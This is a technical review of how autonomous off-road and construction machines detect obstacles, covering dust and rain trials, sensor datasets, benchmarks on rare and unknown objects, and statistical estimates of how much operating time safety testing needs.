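Carruth, Goodin and colleagues at Mississippi State University attempted the most systematic study of bad conditions in *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Factors on Obstacle Detection and Avoidance*. They used a Polaris MRZR-D4, a light off-road vehicle, with a 64-beam lidar. All of the rain and dust was simulated because they could not reproduce either reliably in outdoor tests. They first ran 3,000 simulations in which the vehicle drove at 10 metres per second towards a concrete barrier 1 metre high.

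The vehicle failed in 6.5% of the simulated runs overall, compared with less than 1% in ideal conditions. Rain of up to 28 millimetres an hour made every system perform worse, the stereo camera most of all. A simple lidar program that looked for steep steps in the ground did better than a trained neural network. For dust, the researchers put a cloud directly in front of the barrier and increased its density in eight stages until it was opaque. Those stages aren't measured in grams per cubic metre or metres of visibility, so a site manager can't use them to decide when a machine should stop work.

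The simple lidar program divided the ground into squares half a metre wide and marked a square as an obstacle only if the height within it varied by more than half a metre. So it would find the barrier but would normally miss a 30-centimetre rock or a person lying flat.

The real tests took place on a gravel road and in a recently tilled rice field, with a cardboard box 91 centimetres tall as the obstacle. On gravel, the vehicle made 50 runs at each of four speeds from 5 to 11 metres per second, and 12 of the 200 runs failed. Carruth and colleagues describe ten of these failures, in which the vehicle left the road five times, hit the box or was about to four times, and stopped for no clear reason once. They attribute most of the failures to the satellite positioning receivers, which sometimes calculated the wrong heading at start-up. The matching simulations had no failures, because they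 did not include this fault.

This makes the simulated failure rates for rain and dust doubtful too. The ranking of the sensors is more believable, since it depends less on faults in the rest of the vehicle. A second set of 32,400 simulations showed that a vehicle can also crash after detecting an obstacle. With two of the three path-planning programs, the vehicle hit the box more often at low speed, because the program chose between left and right too late.

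On soft soil, the vehicle completed 50 runs at the lowest speed and only four at higher speeds before the field dried out. None failed, but 50 runs without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 6%. The wheels cut ruts 8 to 15 centimetres deep, which held the vehicle on nearly the same path each time, and it picked up as much as 45 kilograms of mud. The ruts were too shallow to count as obstacles under the half-metre rule, but a program sensitive enough to find small rocks might have stopped for the ruts, as Caterpillar's trucks did in the oil sands.

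Perhaps the most useful result is that larger errors in the lidar point cloud did not reliably predict which simulated runs would fail, even though Carruth and colleagues could compare every point with its true position. A supplier who shows that a filter removes 95% of dust points would therefore still need to test the whole machine to show that it will make fewer nuisance stops or hit fewer things.

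In earlier trials in more varied surroundings, described in *Ambient Awareness for Agricultural Robotic Vehicles*, Reina, Milella and colleagues (2016) fitted a Claas tractor in Denmark and an off-road vehicle in France with stereo cameras, lidar, radar and a thermal camera. The vehicles encountered ditches, people, animals and steep slopes. But a person drove, and the detection software analysed the recordings afterwards, so the trials did not test whether the vehicle would have stopped in time. The researchers put the useful range of stereo cameras at up to 15 to 30 metres, lidar at 30 to 40 and radar at 100 to 150. The lidar figure is out of date, as some later mine recordings used one with a nominal range of 150 metres, but lidar is still sensitive to dust.

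The main source on real dust around a construction machine is still the work by Uchiito and colleagues on Komatsu's tracked carrier. Besides the whirlwind that got through their filter, their map contained cones, survey equipment and drones that had been there only temporarily. They compared two programs for separating the ground from other objects. The more accurate one was too slow for the carrier's onboard computer, and the one that was fast enough handled uneven ground less well. Like the developers of the Autoware dump truck, they show example images and do not count detections or false positives.

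### Dirt on the lens

A camera with mud on its lens may detect nothing, which gives the planner the same input as an empty site. The machine therefore needs to detect when its camera has become unreliable. *ICRA 2025* (2025), a news item from TUM MIRMI, the robotics institute of the Technical University of Munich, describes a model that checks images from an autonomous tractor's camera for signs of dirt, raindrops or fog on the lens. The model diagnoses the problem so that the machine can respond before it fails to detect someone.

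The model was about 98% accurate in hazardous scenarios that the researchers defined in advance. They had difficulty generating realistic bad images, which suggests that at least some of the dirt was artificial. Hydraulic oil, a cracked lens cover or a moth on the glass may not resemble any of these scenarios. The model also checks only cameras, but mud on a construction machine will also hit the lidar.

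A model that is 98% accurate can still give mostly false warnings when few images are degraded. If 100 of 10,000 images are degraded and the model is right 98% of the time on both degraded and clear images, it flags 98 of the degraded images and 198 of the 9,900 clear ones, so about two out of three warnings are false. Mud stays on a lens, whereas many false warnings probably last only a few images. Requiring several seconds of consistent warnings would therefore remove many of the false ones, but it would also delay the real ones.

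### What a dozer's cameras recorded

*Object Detection for Autonomous Dozers* (2022) provides the most detailed figures from a construction machine. Liu and Yaman, both at Bosch, fitted a dozer with cameras and two lidars, and human operators drove it on two sites over three months in summer 2021. The researchers made about 90 recordings of around five minutes each on a working site, and about 30 more on a site where they placed vehicles and obstacles around the dozer in fixed patterns. The detection tests used about 3,000 images, all from one forward-facing camera on the working site.

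The objects were very unevenly distributed across classes. Among the 13 classes used for training, traffic cones made up 45% of all objects and ordinary vehicles 15%. People made up about 6% of all labelled objects. Other dozers and compactors were rare, and the whole set contained only three drum cans.

Liu and Yaman left an even larger group of objects out of the training classes. The labellers had put static objects that fitted no other class into one called "other", and the paper's percentages imply that it contained roughly three in ten of all labelled objects. On a construction site, many rare objects would fall into this class, such as a stray tarpaulin, a broken pallet or an upturned wheelbarrow. The detector may have learned to treat objects in this class as background, as with the animals and debris in nuScenes.

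Liu and Yaman don't report scores for individual classes, so their study doesn't show how well the detectors handled rare ones. They set aside a fifth of the images for testing, and that set probably contained at most one drum can, so even a score for that class would mean little.

The study's best detector had an average precision of 58.4 out of 100 overall, with 72.4 for large objects and 34.5 for small ones. Resolution mattered more than any other setting. Enlarging the input images from 512 to 1,536 pixels on each side raised another detector's score for small objects from 4.2 to 32.3, but the larger images took longer to process.

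Detection also failed on large objects close to the dozer. One detector missed a sprinkler vehicle right beside the dozer, and the human labellers had missed it too. Liu and Yaman explain that the recordings contained few nearby objects. This is probably true of most recordings from heavy machines, because careful drivers keep their distance from objects. Even a common type of vehicle can therefore be rare in the data at close range, where the machine has the least time to stop.

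The images include strong sun, dusk and dust, but the study doesn't report separate scores for each. The test images came from the same site as the training images, and Liu and Yaman don't say whether they kept all frames from a recording in the same set. If they didn't, the detector may have been trained on nearly the same views it was tested on. They list performance on new sites as future work.

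An earlier dataset from an autonomous excavator at a waste recycling plant covered similar objects. *Construction Site Safety Monitoring and Excavator Activity Analysis System* (2021) describes ten hours of video with nine object classes. These include people, trucks, cones and crane hooks, but not animals.

### The larger off-road and mining datasets

Few developers can record everything themselves, so they start with public data. Uchiito and colleagues used two off-road datasets, GOOSE (about 10,000 frames) and RELLIS-3D (about 13,000 frames), but found them too different from construction sites and had to record their own data as well.

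ORAD-3D is several times larger. Min, Mei and colleagues (2025, *Advancing Off-Road Autonomous Driving*) recorded its 57,808 frames in China from winter to summer, on farmland, in forests, along rivers and on gravel roads. Rain accounts for 26% of the frames, fog for 25% and snow for 8%, and 23% were recorded in darkness. The dataset covers a much wider range of weather than FieldSAFE, which was recorded on a single day. But it has no weather category for dust, and only 2% of the frames show muddy ground.

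The dataset is less varied than one might expect from its number of frames. The frames come from 145 drives of about 100 metres each, or about 14.5 kilometres in total, with an average of one frame every 25 centimetres. Neighbouring frames must look almost the same, and a rock beside the track could appear in hundreds of them. The muddy frames amount to only about three drives.

The sensors were mounted on the roof of a Mazda saloon car, so they could record only where a low passenger car can drive, and the cameras sat much lower than those on a haul truck's cab. The labels for drivable ground include puddles, rocks, vehicles and pedestrians, but Min and colleagues name no class for animals. They acknowledge that off-road datasets still have a limited variety of obstacles, and they plan to record more.

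Of the paper's tests, 3D occupancy is the most relevant to unknown objects, because a model can mark a space as full without recognising what fills it. For the best model, the overlap between the space it marked as full and the space that was actually full was only 12% of their combined volume. The best score for finding drivable ground in camera images was much higher, at 70%. The paper doesn't break down either result by weather or type of obstacle, so the results don't show whether models miss more rocks in fog.

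*AutoMine* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) is closer to construction. It contains more than 18 hours of driving at five open-pit mines in northern China, recorded from an SUV, a wide-body truck and a Komatsu 930E mining truck. The team labelled 18,000 frames with about 90,000 boxes in nine classes. Seven are kinds of heavy vehicle or trailer, and the other two are civilian vehicles and pedestrians, so animals and fallen rocks have no class. The team deliberately recorded in snow, dust and sandstorms, but again did not report separate scores for these conditions.

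The table shows the best lidar detector's average precision out of 100, first for boxes in the image and then for boxes in 3D.

| Objects | In the image | In 3D |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks | 81.1 | 55.4 |
| Excavators | 75.4 | 52.1 |
| Civilian vehicles | 62.3 | 41.7 |
| Pedestrians | 50.2 | 37.6 |
| Pedestrians, with a detector trained on trucks too | 37.4 | 31.5 |

The detector performed worst on pedestrians, even though a predicted box had to overlap the true box by only 50% for a person, compared with 70% for a truck. Li and colleagues attribute this to the small number of pedestrians in the data and the few lidar points on each. Adding trucks to the training made pedestrian detection worse because the detector divides space into blocks, and a block size that suits a 15-metre truck is too coarse for a person. Construction sites have the same mix of sizes but usually many more people on foot.

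The same detector did better on ordinary roads, scoring 95.1 on the KITTI benchmark. Slopes explain part of the difference, since most detectors assume that vehicles are level. When Li and colleagues supplied each truck's true pitch angle, the 3D score rose by 2.4 points. Cameras did far worse than lidar in 3D, with no score above 10. *AutoMine* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2025), a later journal paper, presents the collection as a dataset for robot navigation.

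One much smaller dataset does include animals. *Multi-Modal Obstacle Detection in Unstructured Environments with Conditional Random Fields* (2017) uses recordings made in 2013 in Australian orchards and a dairy paddock, with cows among the obstacles. The dataset has an animal class but only 120 labelled frames. Cows are also easy animals to detect because they are large, slow and on the ground.

### Objects nobody thinks to stage

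Staged trials work well for measuring how far away a machine first detects a person, because engineers know exactly where the mannequin is and can repeat the run in fog or at dusk. If fog cuts the detection distance for a standing adult from 60 metres to 25, the operator can lower the speed limit to match. The result should carry over reasonably well from a tractor to an articulated truck if the sensors and their height are similar.

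The weak point of a field trial is the choice of test objects. Liu and Yaman chose their classes by asking construction experts what is common on a site. If the same experts chose the objects for a field trial, they would most likely name the same things. The detector would then be tested only on objects it had been trained to detect, and would pass. An uncommon object such as a tumbleweed would be missing from both the training classes and the trial. Carruth and colleagues raise a related concern about cars, that developers who know the standard test scenarios may build the software to pass them. Acceptance tests for work machines could have the same effect.

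Trials that contain only real obstacles also favour machines that stop too readily. A tractor that stopped for every shadow would avoid every barrel and mannequin. To measure nuisance stops, engineers would have to include harmless objects, such as an empty feed sack or a decoy bird, and run the machine for many hours with nothing in its way. The box tests at Mississippi State came closest, because the vehicle had to drive past the obstacle and finish the course. But each run lasted well under a minute, which is too short for a bird to appear by chance.

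Someone outside the development team could choose some of the objects and keep them secret until the day of the trial. This would cost very little and make it harder to build the software around the test. The trial would still include only things that somebody can imagine and carry to the site, which probably would not have included Deere's birds.

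## Benchmark tests on rare and unknown objects

A benchmark can contain thousands of unusual objects, far more than a field trial could include, but nearly all public benchmarks use road data. In one widely used road dataset, the best detector scores about 80 out of 100 for common classes such as cars but only 29 for rare ones such as strollers. Methods for finding objects that belong to no known class have improved quickly since 2025. However, when set to find nearly every unknown object in lidar data, they still flag far more harmless points than points on unknown objects.

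### What the scores measure

Recall is the share of real obstacles that a detector finds. Average precision also takes false reports into account. Suppose a recording contains four obstacles and a detector makes five reports, which are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, from most to least confident. The detector finds three of the four obstacles, so its recall is 75%. Its precision, the share of reports so far that are right, is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4 at the three correct reports. The missed obstacle counts as 0, and the average of these four numbers gives an average precision of 0.69, or 69 out of 100. Mean average precision is the average over all classes, so a class with a hundred examples counts as much as one with a hundred thousand.

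In camera benchmarks such as AirBirds, a detection usually counts as correct if its box overlaps the true box by enough. A stricter score, average recall, averages the share of objects found at ten required levels of overlap, from 50% to 95%. A detector that found every obstacle with boxes that overlapped the true ones by 72% would pass at five of the ten levels and score 50 out of 100.

The false-positive rate at 95% recall, or FPR95, applies to methods that give every pixel or lidar point an anomaly score. Suppose a recording has 100 points on unknown objects and 100,000 points on ordinary things. Engineers lower the score threshold until the method flags 95 of the 100. If it also flags 2,000 ordinary points, its FPR95 is only 2%, even though about 95% of the flagged points are false positives.

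### How far detectors fell on CODA

In *CODA*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected 1,500 scenes from three road datasets that together contain more than a million. They looked for corner cases, which they define as objects that block the vehicle's path or are about to, and that are either outside the common classes or unusual examples of them. The scenes contain 5,937 such objects in 34 classes, including dogs and strollers, but most are traffic cones and barriers.

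Software made the first selection of scenes for the largest of the three datasets. It removed lidar points on the ground, grouped the others into clusters and drew a box around each cluster in the camera image. It then discarded boxes that mostly covered background, such as buildings, plants or sky, and boxes in which an existing detector recognised a common class. This left about 10% of the million scenes for people to check, and they kept 1,057.

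The best detector had an average recall of 12.8% on CODA, compared with 40.4% on the dataset it was trained on. Even by the loosest standard, 50% overlap, no detector found much more than a quarter of the corner cases. A detector from *Towards Open World Object Detection*, designed to mark unfamiliar objects as unknown, had an average recall of 3.4% on the new classes.

These scores probably exaggerate the problem somewhat, because the selection software had already removed objects that a good detector recognised. But the scoring was lenient in ignoring the class the detector gave, so a dog reported as a car counted as correct.

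Higher recall also came with more false detections. RetinaNet, the detector with the best score, reported far more boxes than the others. In one comparison, it produced 86 boxes per image, while a more selective detector produced 21. When Li and colleagues counted only each detector's ten most confident boxes, the difference in score between these two disappeared.

The selection software detected corner cases better than the detectors did. On a part of CODA that people had chosen without its help, it found 45% of the large corner cases at 50% overlap, while a standard detector found 8%. This supports Autoware's approach of clustering lidar points without classifying them, although the software also used two trained camera models to remove background and familiar objects.

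Newer detectors have made the 2022 finding out of date, at least for everyday photographs. In the benchmark M-OWODB, a detector learns some classes and then has to mark objects of other classes as unknown. *CODE* (2026) describes a detector that finds 86.0% of the unknown objects, compared with 24.6% to 65.1% for three earlier methods. Its mean average precision on the known classes is 70.0, slightly higher than the others. However, the percentages for unknown objects measure recall, which doesn't penalise false reports. A zebra or a toaster in a clear photograph is also much easier to detect than a tarpaulin half buried in soil.

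### Rare classes on the road

In the nuScenes driving data, the most common class has 1,670 times as many labels as the rarest, and the official benchmark drops or merges most of the rare classes. *Towards Scalable Open-World 3D Perception* (Peri, 2026), a doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, restores them and scores detectors on 18 classes. Classes with more than 50,000 labelled objects count as common, and those with fewer than 5,000 count as rare. A detection is correct if its centre is within a set distance of the object's centre, and the score is averaged over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres.

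Retraining a detector on all 18 classes isn't enough to make it detect the rare ones well. CenterPoint, the lidar detector that Autoware also uses, scored 76.4 for common classes and 3.5 for rare ones. An early version was nearly useless at recognising children as children, with a score of 0.1.

*Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023) has since extended the comparison to detectors from 2026. The table gives mean average precision out of 100.

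| Detector | Sensors | Common | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (2021) | Lidar | 76.4 | 43.1 | 3.5 |
| CCF (2026) | Lidar and camera | 79.8 | 56.2 | 9.2 |
| FOMO-3D (2025) | Lidar and camera | 79.9 | 59.6 | 27.6 |
| Late fusion | Lidar and camera | 80.7 | 64.0 | 29.2 |
| Late fusion with perfect camera boxes | Lidar and camera | 85.9 | 73.9 | 73.6 |

Newer models aren't necessarily better at detecting rare classes. CCF, a newer model, is one of the best detectors of cars and adults, but its score on rare objects is less than a third of late fusion's. It is also trained on paired lidar and camera recordings, which contain few examples of anything unusual.

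Late fusion trains a lidar detector and a camera detector separately, then combines their results. The camera detector can therefore also be trained on large collections of ordinary photographs, which contain many more strollers than any driving dataset. The software projects each lidar box onto the camera image and looks for a camera box that overlaps it. If the two boxes have different classes, the software keeps the lidar's position and the camera's class. If the classes match, it combines the detectors' scores.

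Objects that only one sensor detects fare worse. The software deletes a camera detection that has no matching lidar box, and multiplies the score of an unmatched lidar detection by 0.4. If the lidar detects a worker at night with a score of 0.8 and the camera misses them, the score drops to 0.32, below the 0.4 that Autoware's CenterPoint requires by default. This rule may suit a benchmark, where every false detection lowers the overall result, but on a building site it carries much the same risk as requiring both sensors to agree.

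The last row of the table shows that a perfect camera detector would raise the rare-class score from 29.2 to 73.6 with the same lidar detector. The lidar evidently locates most of the rare objects already, and the system mainly fails to recognise them. That is encouraging for work machines, because detecting something solid in a roller's path matters more than identifying it as a stroller.

Peri also measured how much of the error came from confusing similar classes. For construction workers, a version of CenterPoint with camera filtering scored 35.8. When Peri stopped penalizing it for labeling another kind of person a construction worker, the score rose to 52.0. These mistakes hardly matter to a machine that must stop for anyone. For construction vehicles, the same change raised the score only from 29.0 to 31.3, so most of the error there had other causes, such as missed vehicles or detections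 where there was no object.

Late fusion takes extra computing because it runs two detectors. In a separate experiment on long-range detection, Peri combined several lidar detectors specialised for different distances, and the combination took almost three times as long to run as one detector. Running the long-distance detectors less often made the combination about a third more efficient. Peri recommends long-tailed detection mainly for searching recordings after a drive, and argues that for quick reactions on board, measuring how objects move matters more than classifying them.

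### Unknown objects in camera images

Out-of-distribution segmentation is for objects that, unlike rare classes, have no name or training examples. It scores each pixel by how unfamiliar it looks. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, compared about two dozen methods on two road benchmarks. The SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle track has 327 test images, some taken at night or in snow, with 31 kinds of obstacle. LostAndFound has 1,043 images but only seven kinds of obstacle.

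The best method on the obstacle track, RbA, had an average precision of 95.1 and an FPR95 of 0.08%, but on LostAndFound these were 79.3 and 22.6%. In a million pixels of clear road, RbA would wrongly flag about 800 at the obstacle track rate and 226,000 at the LostAndFound rate. A supplier who quotes only the obstacle track result would therefore mislead readers about how the method performs elsewhere.

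Another method, LR, had an FPR95 of 100% on LostAndFound, meaning it would have to flag the entire road to find 95% of the obstacle pixels. Yet it found whole objects on that benchmark better than any other method in the comparison. Presumably it missed a few obstacles completely and outlined the others well. FPR95 is a severe measure because it depends heavily on the hardest few percent of pixels, but those pixels may be the ones that matter for safety.

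Pixel scores also favour large objects, because a small object such as a brick contributes so few pixels that missing it barely lowers a method's score. RbA had the best pixel score on the obstacle track, but when Shoeb and colleagues counted whole objects, it scored 57 out of 100, compared with 78 for LR.

Most of the leading methods were trained with artificial unknowns, which are objects cut out of everyday photographs and pasted into road scenes. Shoeb and colleagues warn that a method may learn to recognise the pasted objects and still fail on new ones. Little research has examined how the choice of pasted objects affects the result.

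Improving the general image model may help more than refining the anomaly score. Shoeb and colleagues rebuilt an older method, Maximized Entropy, on DINOv2, a network trained on a very large number of unlabelled images. On LostAndFound, the method's FPR95 fell from 9.7% to 1.15%, lower than that of any specialised method in the comparison, and its average precision rose from 77.9 to 85.4, also the highest. Developers of work machines could try this with fairly little effort, since they would be replacing only the underlying network.

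### Unknown objects in lidar data

Lidar methods were far behind until recently. Taha and colleagues could not find a dataset with both camera and lidar recordings that was designed for testing unknown objects in 3D, so they generated their own in a simulator. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025) fills this gap with recordings from eight cameras and a lidar. It has 70 sequences with unknown objects (19 for validation and 51 for testing) and two training sequences without any. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of road datasets, the STU researchers placed some of the objects themselves, such as a computer monitor, and found others in traffic, such as a bucket.

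The best method in the original STU comparison reached an average precision of 5.17. Neural Distribution Prior, a lidar method by Li and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, raised this to 61.31 in April 2026. The table compares it with two older methods on the test set. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores for whole objects.

| Method | Average precision | FPR95 | Objects found per 100 | False objects per 100 real ones |
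|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit | 0.95 | 81.49% | 26 | about 2,300 |
| Deep Ensemble | 5.17 | 58.05% | 17 | about 200 |
| Neural Distribution Prior | 61.31 | 3.30% | 26 | about 38 |

The new method therefore finds no more objects than MaxLogit, but it makes about one-sixtieth as many false reports. That is a large improvement for a machine that stops for each report. Missing 74 out of 100 unknown objects would still be unacceptable on a working site. A machine would probably miss fewer in practice, because the test counts an object as found only if the flagged points match its outline fairly well. A planner could stop the machine for a chair even if the software had flagged only its back.

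The method creates its own unknown objects for training. It picks a flat patch of road in a lidar scan, generates a smooth random pattern over it and raises the highest parts of the pattern above the surface. This makes a randomly shaped lump, which the software labels as unknown. A second component learns the network's usual pattern of scores for each class and adjusts the anomaly score accordingly. Without this adjustment, average precision on the validation set fell from 74.2 to 58.7.

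Li and colleagues also tried training only on real objects outside the dataset's standard classes, such as rubbish bins and parking meters. Average precision was just 2.1, apparently because the software learned what those particular objects look like rather than what makes an object unfamiliar. The "other" class in the Bosch dozer recordings may therefore not work as ready-made training data for unknown objects.

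False alarms are easier to judge as a number of points than as a rate. *ReinSeg* (2026), which presents a newer method combining lidar with cameras, reports that STU's validation set has 1,960 scans with 193.9 million usable points, of which 87,499 belong to unknown objects. That is about 99,000 points per scan, including about 45 on unknown objects. Neural Distribution Prior had an FPR95 of 1.43% on this set. If Li and colleagues scored the same points, it would correctly flag about 42 points per scan and wrongly flag about 1,400.

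A filter that discards clusters of fewer than 10 points would delete nearly all of those 1,400 points if they were scattered over the whole scene, but if they formed clusters of 10 or more, each cluster could cause a nuisance stop. *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026), which tests another lidar method, reports that uncertainty remained along the boundaries between classes, in classes with few examples and at long range. Errors along a boundary, such as the edge between road and pavement, could easily form clusters.

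The method recognizes ordinary objects almost as well as the same network without anomaly detection. On the validation set, their overall scores for known classes were 52.4 and 52.7, respectively.

Cameras alone do much worse on the same kind of object. ProOOD, by Zhang and colleagues, gives each small cube of the surroundings an anomaly score. On 578 images from STU, its average precision was 8.0 when a flagged cube had to be within 0.8 metres of the real object, and 24.2 when it had to be within 1.2 metres. An error of 1.2 metres is too large for a machine that passes workers at close range.

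On images with artificial objects added, the same method scored 27.9 and 62.7, so a test with artificial objects can make a detector look much better than it is. Zhang and colleagues report that the method improved results on rare known classes by 24.8%, but the score rose only from 3.5 to 4.4 out of 100.

### Detectors that work from a list of words

An open-vocabulary detector looks for whatever the user types in, so an engineer could add "tumbleweed" without retraining it. But someone has to think of the word first, and Deere would have known to add "bird" only after birds had stopped its tractor. *Auto-Vocabulary 3D Object Detection* (2025) points out that the usual tests only measure how well a detector matches the user's list, not whether it can discover anything else.

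The tests also contain few rare objects. *3D Open-Vocabulary Detection via Visual Alignment and Generative Captions* (2026) evaluates a new detector on the three classes of the Waymo dataset and the ten common classes of nuScenes. The detector gets no labels for these classes, but they are common objects such as cars and pedestrians. According to the paper, box quality had distorted most earlier open-vocabulary results on nuScenes, meaning that those results depended heavily on how well the software located objects. Locating objects well also matters most for stopping.

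Open-vocabulary detectors do much worse when labels are unusual. One such detector, GroundingDINO, scores 48 on a dataset of everyday photographs that it was not trained on. Roboflow100-VL collects 100 datasets of things that seldom appear online, with labels that include scientific names, acronyms and materials. Most methods struggled to reach 10 on it when given only class names or a few examples. Construction sites also have many objects with unusual names, such as grade stakes, windrows and trench boxes.

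Even common words can cause errors. In one road dataset, "truck" means only the cab and the trailer is a separate object, but an open-vocabulary detector marks both together as a truck. Peri found that "barrier" was also ambiguous. Test scores can also be too high, because the huge image collections used for training often contain the supposedly new classes. The 86% in *CODE* could be too high for the same reason.

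When Ma and colleagues used GroundingDINO as the camera half of their late-fusion system, it scored 26.0 for rare classes, while a conventional detector with a fixed list of classes scored 29.2. An open vocabulary therefore has no clear advantage when the rare classes are known in advance.

Researchers have run few relevant tests on general vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. Peri found that GPT-4o was highly confident but wrong about debris. *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (2026) describes a test of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the open model LLaVA on road images. The test counts three kinds of error: invented objects, missed objects and wrong totals. But the prompt lists only ordinary vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights as relevant, so the test doesn't measure how well the models detect an animal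 or a fallen load.

*RRS-10K* (2026) tests rare scenes, but in images taken from above. The best model scored 80% on noisy images and 82% on partly hidden objects, while many others scored 40% to 60% or less on the partly hidden objects. Several models were over 98% accurate at rejecting descriptions of things that weren't there. If the same pattern holds on the ground, dust and obstruction would be a bigger problem than models reporting obstacles that don't exist. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are now old models, so their errors are weak evidence about current ones.

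Response time would limit how a machine could use such a model. If an answer took one second, a tracked carrier at 10 km/h would travel 2.8 metres before it could begin to brake. The operator could still use the model after a stop, when a one-second delay hardly matters, to check whether the obstacle is a bird or a bag.

### How far the results carry over to a work site

Road benchmarks are made for cameras at the height of a car. Shoeb and colleagues excluded the RoadAnomaly dataset partly because its camera height and viewpoint were unrealistic for ordinary automated driving. An excavator's cameras are several metres up and look down at the ground, so RoadAnomaly may be closer to a work machine's view than the data they kept.

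The ground is probably a greater difficulty. Neural Distribution Prior learns to flag lumps on a flat road, but building sites are full of lumps. Without retraining, it might flag every rut, clod and spoil heap. Developers could create artificial unknowns on rough ground instead, but the software would then have to learn to distinguish lumps of soil from similarly shaped objects. Nobody seems to have tested this approach.

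Detectors can also fail when they run at a different range from the one they were trained for. Peri trained a lidar detector called TransFusion for ranges up to 100 metres, and its score dropped to almost zero when it ran at 50 or 150 metres. The other detectors in that experiment did better. Still, an excavator mostly needs to detect things within 20 metres, so a detector built for road distances needs a new test at that range before anyone relies on it.

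Some classes that are rare on roads are common on sites. A developer with recordings from a few projects would soon have thousands of examples of construction workers and excavators, so the scores of 35.8 and 29.0 are weak evidence of how well a detector trained on site data would perform. Detectors on sites should still do worst on whatever their training data lacks, and a camera should still help lidar to recognise rare objects as long as the lens is clean.

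Motion estimates seem to transfer best. Peri trained a model, UniFlow, on several road datasets to estimate how each lidar point moves between scans, without classifying objects. It also worked on recordings from a highway truck that were not in its training data. When Peri added object classes to the task, training on the combined data still improved the motion estimates for the truck but worsened classification on unfamiliar data. A work machine could use motion to tell a bird from a rock, although dust also moves.

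### Objects that fly or keep coming back

None of these benchmarks tests an object that repeatedly approaches the sensor. CODA's selection software discarded boxes that mostly covered sky, so it would probably have discarded a bird flying above the horizon. It also deleted points at ground level, partly to remove tin cans and small branches, and this could also have removed a bird on the ground. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives buckets, chairs and surfboards as examples of STU's staged objects, none of which fly or come back. The AirBirds images show flying birds, but they come from stationary cameras beside a runway.

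Taha and colleagues give the example of an object flying towards the vehicle, but their test for harmful objects would handle it poorly. The test labels an object harmful if enough of it lies inside a zone ahead of the vehicle. The zone's length in metres is twice the vehicle's speed in metres per second, plus a minimum safe distance, regardless of the object's speed. With a minimum distance of 5 metres, a roller moving at 2 m/s has a 9-metre zone. The test would therefore label a brick harmless when it is 10 metres away and closing at 10 m/s, then harmful a tenth of a second later.

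Adding birds to an existing benchmark wouldn't be enough, because the usual scores would hide failures to detect them. If a lidar test contains an armchair with 1,900 points and ten passes by a bird with 10 points each, a method that finds the whole armchair but never detects the bird has a point-level recall of 95%. As in field trials, the scores would also hide needless stops, because a detector that halts a roller every time the bird passes would get full marks for finding it.

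A more useful benchmark would consist of long recordings from a moving machine, in which birds and people leave and return. It would use the same threshold for both, and count stops per hour for birds and missed stops for people.

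## How much operating time it takes to meet rare conditions

A recording must be long enough to contain the events that engineers want to measure, which for rare conditions can mean hundreds of thousands of machine-hours. Two formulas help estimate the time needed. One gives an upper limit on the rate of an event that has not yet happened, and the other estimates the chance that the next event will be of a kind nobody has logged. Both give results that are too optimistic when events come in clusters, as they often do on work sites.

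### What a clean record can establish

If a machine fails to detect a person at a constant average rate of λ times per hour, independently from hour to hour, the chance of no such failure in N hours is e^(−λN). This is about 5% when λN is 3, so a machine with a rate above 3/N would go N hours without a failure less than 5% of the time. After N hours without a failure, the upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence is therefore about 3/N, which is known as the rule of three.

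For example, suppose a fleet of excavators ran for 5,000 hours, about what Raise Robotics reports for its robots, without failing to detect a person. The rate of missed detections could still be as high as 3/5,000, or 0.0006 per hour. At that rate, a hundred machines each working 2,000 hours a year would miss someone 120 times a year. The true number may be zero, but 5,000 hours are too few to tell.

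To show that this fleet would miss someone less than once a year, the company would need 600,000 hours without a miss, or three years of work by all 100 machines. One miss in the first 5,000 hours would raise the upper limit on misses from 120 to about 190 a year.

The same reasoning gives the time needed to encounter something rare. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) assumes that an unknown scenario category exists and calculates how many scenarios engineers must collect to find it along with all the known ones. If the unknown category makes up one in 1,000 scenarios, engineers need about 3,000 scenarios for a 95% chance of finding just that category.

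Cars need far more driving because the target rates are lower. Koopman's *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) recommended testing for 3 to 10 times the average distance between mishaps, which is up to a billion miles if the target is one critical mishap per 100 million miles. A RAND study estimated that 8.8 billion miles were required, which would take 100 cars about 400 years of driving day and night. The software researcher Derek Jones objected, in a mailing-list discussion quoted in Chambers's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover that distance in only 14 years.

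These calculations do not include what engineers knew before testing. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, argue that earlier evidence can help substantially if the design gives strong reasons to expect safety. Such reasons are harder to establish for a trained object detector than for a mechanical stop button.

### The chance that the next stop is of a new kind

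The rule of three applies to an event that someone has already thought of. For events nobody has thought of, there is an estimate named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, which *STADS* (2018), a framework for software testing, traces to Turing's wartime work on the Enigma code:

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of all events

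If a fleet has logged 10,000 stops, and 120 causes appear only once, the chance that the next stop has a cause new to the developers is 120/10,000, or 1.2%. That is about one stop in 83.

*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) explains why this works. If we remove one stop from the log and find no others of its kind among the remaining 9,999, that stop would have been a surprise. This happens only for stops whose kind appears exactly once in the log, which is 120 of the 10,000.

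The estimate is fairly accurate when events are independent. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case mean squared error at about 0.61/n for n events, or a typical error of 0.8 percentage points for 10,000 stops. The error should be much smaller here, because the worst case arises when roughly 40% of events are one of a kind.

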